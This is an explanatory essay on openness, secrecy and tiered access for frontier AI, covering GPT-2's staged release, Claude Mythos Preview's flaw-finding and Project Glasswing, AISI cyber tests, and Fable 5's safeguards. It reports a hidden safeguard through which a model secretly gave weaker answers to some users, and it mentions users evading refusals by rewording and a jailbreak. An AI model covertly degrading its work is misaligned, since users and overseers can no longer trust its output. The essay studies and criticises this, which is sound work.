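# Openness, secrecy and public education as responses to AI risk

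## What is disputed, and what can be open or closed

Companies, researchers and governments disagree about how much of artificial intelligence the rest of the world should be able to see and use. They disagree most sharply about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the models' own developers warn that such systems may soon help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The recurring questions are whether companies should develop frontier AI in public view and whether educating people can take the place of limiting what they can access.

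For decades, researchers in companies and universities routinely published their methods. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, recounts that Google and Facebook gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, frameworks on which much of machine learning depends. It also quotes OpenAI, which said in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". By the autumn of 2026, companies no longer released the strongest models to everyone at once. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) described a pattern in which a company first gives a model to organisations it trusts and may release it to the public later. Google limited Gemini 4 Argon at launch to selected cybersecurity workers, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations.

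### Four things a developer can open or close

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a user can get). A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if its maker publishes neither the training data nor the code.

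A developer can separately publish or withhold its research methods, meaning the papers, code and training techniques that another developer could use to build something comparable. It can let everybody use the model, meaning send it requests, or limit use to vetted customers or its own staff. It can also share or withhold information about risks and incidents, such as test results, known dangers and accounts of what went wrong. Transparency means giving outsiders information about a model, its risks, how it was made or its failures, and it need not include the weights.

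Suppose a company builds a model named Heron. It sells access to anyone with a credit card, publishes a long report on Heron's safety tests and discloses every serious failure within a week. It keeps the weights on guarded servers and tells nobody how it trained them. A health official who wants to know whether Heron can help someone make a pathogen would call the company open, but a university group that wants to study the model's internals would call it closed. Now suppose new managers put the weights on the internet and stop publishing the tests. The university group can now study the model, but the official no longer gets the test results. Whether Heron has become more open depends on which of the four things is meant.

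Both versions of Heron have real counterparts. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025, it mentioned no pre-release safety tests in the accompanying report, according to *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The article acknowledges that DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders could not tell. OpenAI did nearly the reverse in September 2026, when it announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk classification and limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to vetted users, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI Models* (2026).

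The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), called openness "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions". He thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was good in both the short and the long run. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities, however, could tighten the competition to build advanced AI first, until any developer that slowed down for safety would fall behind. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, similarly distinguishes technical information, such as papers and source code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts.

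Some information is useful to both competitors and regulators. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Rivals can use them to see how far OpenAI has got, and regulators can use them to see how fast the technology is moving. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would benefit but judged that the need for shared safety measures was more important. Contrary to Bostrom's worry about capabilities, he hopes that laboratories able to compare their progress will agree to limit it. It is unknown whether they will, and perplexity may be a poor way to compare companies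 that train on different data.

### Restriction, and three aims of education

A restriction is a limit on who may build, hold, use or learn about a model. Companies restrict their own products, as Google did with Argon, and governments impose restrictions by law or order. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models for almost three weeks to comply with American export controls, as Xataka noted. A government can bind firms that disagree with it and, in a democracy, is accountable to courts and voters, whereas a company can write its own criteria, which outsiders cannot check. A company may also have mixed motives, since limited access protects a commercial lead as well as the public, according to the same article.

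People who recommend education as the alternative have at least three aims. One is to protect users by teaching them AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use AI, judge its output and understand its risks. For example, Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, want schools and parents to talk with children about the technology. Another aim is to train more researchers. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a "research commons" with public and philanthropic money and enough computing power for academics to work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. A third aim is to inform voters. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, argues that teachers, communities and the public deserve more of a say, citing Stanford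 University figures that show industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

These aims call for opening different things. A parent needs plain information about risks, not model weights. A researcher may also need the weights and methods. A voter needs to know what companies have built, including models they have not released. Education is also a more plausible substitute for restriction against some risks than others. People who learn to doubt cloned voices can protect themselves, but educating the public does not stop someone who wants to make a pathogen. In that case, education can at most supply more people to work on defences.

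### The claims on each side

Advocates of openness argue that it helps people find mistakes. "Safety is not secrecy," Konwinski writes, and he credits the progress of medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge assumptions and find errors. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives a small example from AI, in which OpenAI's own tests failed to catch an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users, a fault that outside experts might have spotted. Advocates also fear concentrated power, because if a few companies own the only capable models, every school and small business must take what those companies offer, on their terms. Revanur (2024), the founder of a youth movement for safer AI, raises the issue of consent in *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy*, objecting that a handful of executives were deciding everyone's future "without the rest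 of us having a say".

Advocates of restriction answer that some releases cannot be undone. According to Transformer, people discovered after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate even though the model was eventually withdrawn. Advocates add that attackers and rivals also read what is published for defenders. A developer that publishes its methods helps competitors catch up, including less careful ones, and so has less time to spend on safety.

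Many of these arguments are compatible. The arguments from error and consent are strongest for information about risks, and the argument from permanence is strongest for weights, so a person can accept all three and want Heron's test results published and its weights kept secret. The two sides conflict directly over concentrated power, which is harder to address this way because a company that publishes excellent safety reports still owns the only copy of the model.

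### Harm from true information

The restrictive side takes its basic concept from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several forms, including data, idea and attention hazards. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the details themselves are dangerous. The idea of making a bomb by nuclear fission was an idea hazard because a capable physicist could work out the rest. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. An adversary has countless ways to do damage, and a well-meant warning may narrow his search.

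In AI, model weights resemble the data hazard, and an announcement of what a new model can do resembles the attention hazard. Secrecy does not eliminate these hazards. Bostrom observed that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary infers that a hidden idea must be valuable. He did not try to measure how common or serious the harms from information are against the benefits of knowledge. The concept of an information hazard is therefore a reason for caution, but the strength of that reason has to be judged case by case.

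Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose weighing a publication by whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore helps people most when they are skilled enough to use a result but not skilled enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps strong teams, finished code helps weaker ones, and model weights help those who could not pay for the training.

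There are more questions to ask about defenders: whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people will now work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and how much money and effort it would take to distribute.

Disclosure does well on this test for software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates carry it to users. It does badly in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, because the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

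Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because many of its misuses exploit social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example. People have good reason to trust familiar voices, and a software update cannot remove that habit. As for public education, some researchers proposed simply to "warn society" that more of what it reads would be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information too.

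They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and civilian control over science, which might still justify publishing. Since then, models have become able to find software flaws themselves. In one internal test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. Disclosure has worked best in software security, but a patch fixes one flaw, while anyone who holds the weights of a flaw-finding model can keep looking for others. The balance then depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can find them.

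Supporters of a release often reply that its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, is small. In their method, Shevlane and Dafoe take account of what attackers could discover for themselves, but they exclude the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

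### Who holds which position

Open-weight developers and the researchers around them want the most openness. In Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, Nathan Lambert says that at the Allen Institute for AI he has argued for publishing every part of the training process so that anyone can learn from it and build on it. He calls this position extreme and says he takes it partly to move moderate opinion toward openness. He worries most that powerful AI will make companies more powerful. Others in this camp attach conditions. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports open weights where developers and public institutions can manage the risks.

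Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models and publish some information about risks, but keep the weights and most of the methods secret. Their best argument for this is that a company that runs the model itself can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Chatham House reports that critics suspect market value matters to the laboratories as much as safety.

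A third group wants AI companies to be transparent but does not insist that they release model weights. It includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, and Dean Ball, later a White House adviser. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, describe companies' private, internal development as a serious threat to society. Transformer quotes Kokotajlo and Ball as writing that deliberate regulation "is simply impossible" if the public has no idea what companies are building. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI when it released its perplexity figures without weights, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Lambert shares many of this group's goals, but he is motivated by fear of a slow build-up of corporate power rather than the sudden leap in AI capability that they fear.

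Advocates of tight security regard releasing models as the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Estonian public broadcasting that releasing open-weight models could, within about a year, be comparable to handing a weapon to billions of people. He argues in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* that nobody can stop software from spreading, so restrictions have to be built into the chips that run it.

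The last camp wants developers to stop. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff were alarmed by models the two companies had not released. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want training halted, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Nate Soares, who warns that superintelligent AI could end humanity, says that no single actor knows how to stop and that governments will have to coordinate, in remarks reproduced in Fair Observer's *The Luxury of Discussion*. A halt would leave no new models to keep secret, but anyone enforcing it would have to know what companies were training, so this camp also has a stake in transparency.

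The general arguments cannot settle a particular case, because so much depends on the details. A company may hide a model's weights from rivals but show them to a government tester. It can end a customer's access in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The same questions therefore apply to each withheld model, leak, release or law: what a company or government hid or opened, from whom or to whom, what followed, and whether anyone could undo it.

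## Two withheld models: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have held models back over safety fears since at least 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and released it in stages. Seven years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it was good at breaking into software. Both companies wanted to use the delay to prepare people for the model. OpenAI gained little from its delay because others soon built equivalent models. Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger, but programmers have so far repaired only a small part of the flaws its model found.

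### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, it announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. In February 2019 it departed from this openness when it published a paper on GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters (individual weights), and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test the model for bias and prepare for misuse, and to let society adapt.

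OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that this let the company study the risks and benefits of one size before releasing the next. Outside partners did some of this work. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of readers in a Cornell University experiment judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. However, a person had helped to pick the samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.

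By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A team at Brown University then published the weights of its own 1.5-billion-parameter version before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could reproduce many of the results with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, which it was not. They also thought defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

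OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's weights but published most of the method, so a competent team could work out the rest. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the GPT-2 paper was enough for anyone with moderate skill and a modest budget to reproduce the model.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) but no case of anyone using it that way. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or OpenAI may have been looking in the wrong places. Delaying the final stage is unlikely to explain the lack of evidence, because a comparable model was already free to download.

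Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision as useful practice, saying that researchers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes work and that OpenAI was creating one. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview.

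### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws in software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Within a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

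To use a software flaw in an attack, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method for taking advantage of it. Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the same set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. A later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), names the ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

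Carlini and colleagues added that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. If that is right, every laboratory that builds a better programming assistant will eventually build a model that is better at breaking into computer systems, whether or not it intends to.

Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to the model for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, and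 donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days, and published its first results after 45.

### How a head start for defenders works

The plan rests on the fact that attackers and defenders want to find the same flaws. If defenders search first with the better tool, they can remove the flaws before an attacker gets a tool that good. For a single flaw, it goes like this:

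1. A partner, or Anthropic itself, runs the model on a piece of software and gets a list of suspected flaws.
2. A security expert reproduces each one, to weed out false alarms, and judges how serious it is.
3. The expert privately tells the maintainers, the people responsible for the software.
4. The maintainers write a patch, a corrected piece of code, and release it.
5. Users install the patch.
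6. Anthropic publishes the details, normally 90 days after the report or about 45 days after the patch.

The flaw is harmless only once users have finished the fifth step. Call the length of the head start *H*. Defenders win the race for a particular flaw if

time to find + time to confirm and report + time to patch + time to install < *H*

and *H* ends as soon as attackers get a comparable model, either because a rival has released one or because somebody has leaked the original.

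Suppose the model finds a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software in week 4. An expert confirms it three weeks later, the maintainers take two weeks to write a patch, and most hospitals install it within another ten weeks. Those hospitals are protected by week 19, well within a six-month head start. Now suppose the maintainers already have 50 reports waiting and don't open this one for ten weeks. The same hospitals may then not be protected until week 29, after the head start has ended.

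Installing patches deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a patch may temporarily increase the danger to users who are slow to update. Attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also write exploits for flaws that maintainers had fixed but many users had not yet patched.

Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better in British government tests the more computing the testers paid for. If so, defenders have to spend more on looking for flaws in their software than attackers will. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Apple could easily pay that, but a volunteer who maintains a small library could not, which is one argument for the free credits.

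### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

At launch, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75.

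Those 530 were the serious flaws. Coopersmith (2026) sent the totals for flaws of every severity to an open-source security mailing list the day after Anthropic's update, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
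| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of open reports tripled even though the share patched doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while the number of reports grew by about 21 a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

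That projection is probably too gloomy. Anthropic misses some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. Many of the flaws are also minor. The two columns count slightly different things, because Anthropic had found many duplicates by November and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

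Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only patched flaws, and most had not yet been patched. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Many were already dealing with a flood of worthless reports written by other people's AI tools.

Companies that searched their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Businesses using a publicly available Claude model fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because these businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects mostly depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. The head start therefore helps most where the organisation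 that finds a flaw also employs the people who can fix it. Giving volunteers better search tools does little unless somebody also pays for repairs, and the $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million for searching.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, expects other researchers using AI to find many of the same flaws while they are still in Anthropic's backlog, and it worries that attackers will find some too. By November Anthropic had a list of almost 38,000 suspected flaws. Outside experts had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic therefore knows of a very large number of probable weaknesses in software that is in use, and most of the software's users do not know which programs are affected.

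### Rivals and leaks

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI moved faster, giving Astra its "Critical" rating in September, five months after the Mythos announcement. The rating does not directly compare Astra with Mythos Preview, but it suggests that Anthropic was alone at this level for months rather than years.

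Defenders keep their head start until attackers can freely use an equally capable model. If a second laboratory such as OpenAI builds one but also restricts its dangerous features, the head start continues and more defenders can share it. The head start ends permanently if somebody publishes the weights of such a model, so the longest it can last depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

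The defenders' third condition, that nobody leaks the model, failed on the first day. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, after the group had given it screenshots and a live demonstration. The members belonged to a private online chat about unreleased AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own.

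This was a leak of access, which is less serious than a leak of weights, because Anthropic still held the model and could cut the group off once it knew. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how somebody leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, 12 days after the company began offering it on its own servers. Stability AI could not cut off the people who had the weights. Even so, a group of hobbyists used Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most closely guarded models in the world, for two weeks, and the public learned of it from journalists after the group gave Bloomberg a demonstration. A foreign intelligence service would have kept its access secret. Anthropic later, and sensibly, required each new partner to meet its security requirements before getting access, but every additional partner is another place where someone can get in.

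Fortune instead concluded from the episode that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that slow repairs leave defenders exposed, whoever has the model. Restricting access gives defenders more time, but this helps only if they use it to install patches.

### How exceptional was the danger?

Anthropic had an interest in describing its model as uniquely powerful, so the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same kinds of tests on earlier models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, so it could compare Mythos Preview with them.

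AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, according to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when all of them were improving rapidly.

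The April tests also showed limits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened (carefully secured) networks by itself. This offers some reassurance to a large bank, but much less to a school running old software.

A month later, AISI got stronger results with a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic could not have known these results when it decided to restrict the release, but they make that decision look better.

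AISI's May results, however, weaken the idea that the danger was unique to Anthropic. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the tests. AISI could not tell whether the results showed a new trend or a single jump.

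Sceptics have also argued that smaller, publicly available models could find some of the same flaws, in which case withholding Mythos Preview would achieve little. Anthropic partly conceded this in its May update, writing that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them.

Comparisons of this kind can easily leave out the hard part, which is finding a flaw without knowing where it is. A researcher who already knows can show a small model the right page of code and ask what is wrong with it. Anthropic's testers had to search whole projects without knowing whether there was anything to find, and they counted the false alarms. A small model that calls every page suspicious would pass the researcher's test, but its false alarms would make it useless for searching a whole project.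 The comparison also has to include exploitation, where Opus 4.6 succeeded 2 times on the Firefox flaws and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic ran that test itself, but AISI's simulated attacks, in which the model has to carry a break-in through to the end, also suggest that Mythos Preview is better at exploitation.

The claim of marginal risk therefore holds much better for finding flaws than for complete attacks. This also means defenders outside Project Glasswing could have started on the easier flaws at once with the models they already had, as the businesses that fixed 2,100 of them did.

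### Objections to letting a company decide

Project Glasswing let a private company choose whose software would become safer first. Tech Brew (2026) described the partners as a "handpicked group" and pointed out in its headline that a group of strangers had got the model before the US government's own cybersecurity agency. Anthropic admitted in June that power, water, healthcare and communications, where a successful attack can endanger lives, had not been well represented among the first partners.

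Anthropic can reply that the benefits reach far beyond the partners. Hundreds of millions of people use software from Apple, Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, and when these organisations fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. In June Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them from the neglected industries. This is a good defence of the partners Anthropic started with, but it does not explain why Anthropic should choose them. Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

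The 2021 survey of general-purpose models proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a withheld model. Such a board would be more likely to give access to people the developer had not thought of. It would also protect testers, who might otherwise soften an unflattering result for fear of losing access next time. That concern applies even to AISI, whose early access depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be best suited to this work in the medium term, but in October security professionals who wanted access were still applying to Anthropic.

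A second complaint is that outsiders had to take the company's word for most of its findings. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this. They could not describe flaws that were still open to attack, so they published cryptographic hashes of their reports on some of them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but changing a single letter of the document changes the hash. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company has not altered the text since publishing the original hash.

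This is a good method, and developers in other fields with dangerous findings could copy it. However, a matching hash shows only that Anthropic had written a particular report by a particular date, not that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help. To judge those things, readers depend on the outside experts who review the reports and the maintainers who respond to them. Anthropic's running totals also combine flaws found by Mythos Preview with flaws found by its other models, so nobody outside the company can use them to work out how much the withheld model added. Outsiders would need to know that to judge whether withholding it was worthwhile.

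Etzioni's suspicion about GPT-2's fanfare also applies to Mythos. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how good the product is, and Anthropic planned to charge its partners for the model once their free credits ran out. The suspicion is reasonable, but the announcement could be both good advertising and true, and AISI's results do not depend on Anthropic's motives. OpenAI in 2019 had little to show except worrying samples of text, whereas Anthropic could point to patched flaws in well-known software, which anyone could inspect, and to a government laboratory's tests of the model.

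### Access by tiers spreads

Anthropic meant Mythos Preview to be an exception while the company worked on safeguards strong enough for a general release. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had such safeguards yet. It went on to build more models of this class, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and restricted access became a normal way to release a powerful model.

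Google withheld all of Gemini 4 Argon from the public at launch, while OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's features. On 6 October Anthropic adopted an arrangement closer to OpenAI's. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and those who qualify face fewer automatic blocks on cybersecurity work. Project Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

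Restricting features affects ordinary users less, since they can still use the model to write letters and check tax returns. But it depends on software that can distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's, and these often look the same because both attackers and defenders start by asking where a program is weak. Restricting the whole model avoids that problem but denies its harmless uses to everyone without access. Either way, a small hospital's security team has to apply to each company separately.

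## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a hidden limit and a government shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began selling a model of the Mythos class to the general public. Within four days it had apologised for secretly weakening some of the model's answers, and the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign users. Anthropic had described this limit on the answers in a public document but didn't tell users when it applied the limit to them. Everyone could see the effect of the order, but officials released almost none of the evidence behind it.

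### The limit users could not see

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to Project Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains that whenever the classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's answers to train another), the older model Opus 4.8 would answer instead and Anthropic would tell the user.

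The post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in one paragraph of its 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, such as designing the chips or the training systems, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without telling them. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote (steering vectors), or by retraining a small number of its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

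Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) that it set the limit because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop developers who were willing to break it.

Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the limit, which it gave only after the protests. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation. A user who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

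Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

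By 10 June Anthropic had apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, or come back to software developers with a reason for the refusal.

A visible refusal is better for the user than a secretly weakened answer, even if both affect the same requests. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable 5 to repair a program that trains a language model. If the model refuses, she can use another tool or complain that the classifier misread her request. If it gives her weaker code without telling her, she may spend a month on the results and conclude that her own idea was wrong. Hidden limits also harm users outside the 0.03 percent, because anyone working on a related subject who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether Anthropic intended it. Anthropic receives fewer corrections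 too, since users cannot report false alarms they don't notice.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had every right to refuse such requests and that its serious mistake was hiding the limit. *Behold Mythos!* objected even to the visible limit, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build a rival to its products. Disclosing the limit also doesn't resolve Howard's complaint about power, because Anthropic's own researchers can still use the model for work that it refuses to do for others.

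The episode suggests that system cards are useful, even when they are very long. Critics could object because Anthropic had published the paragraph. Without it, users would have had little more than a suspicion that the model was oddly bad at some tasks.

### The order of 12 June

The government's intervention began before the argument over the hidden limit had died down. Anthropic's statements and the press give this sequence:

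- 2 June: The White House issued an executive order on AI. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic released both models. A source close to the company said it had told the government of its plans several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
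- 11 June: Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials at night about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.
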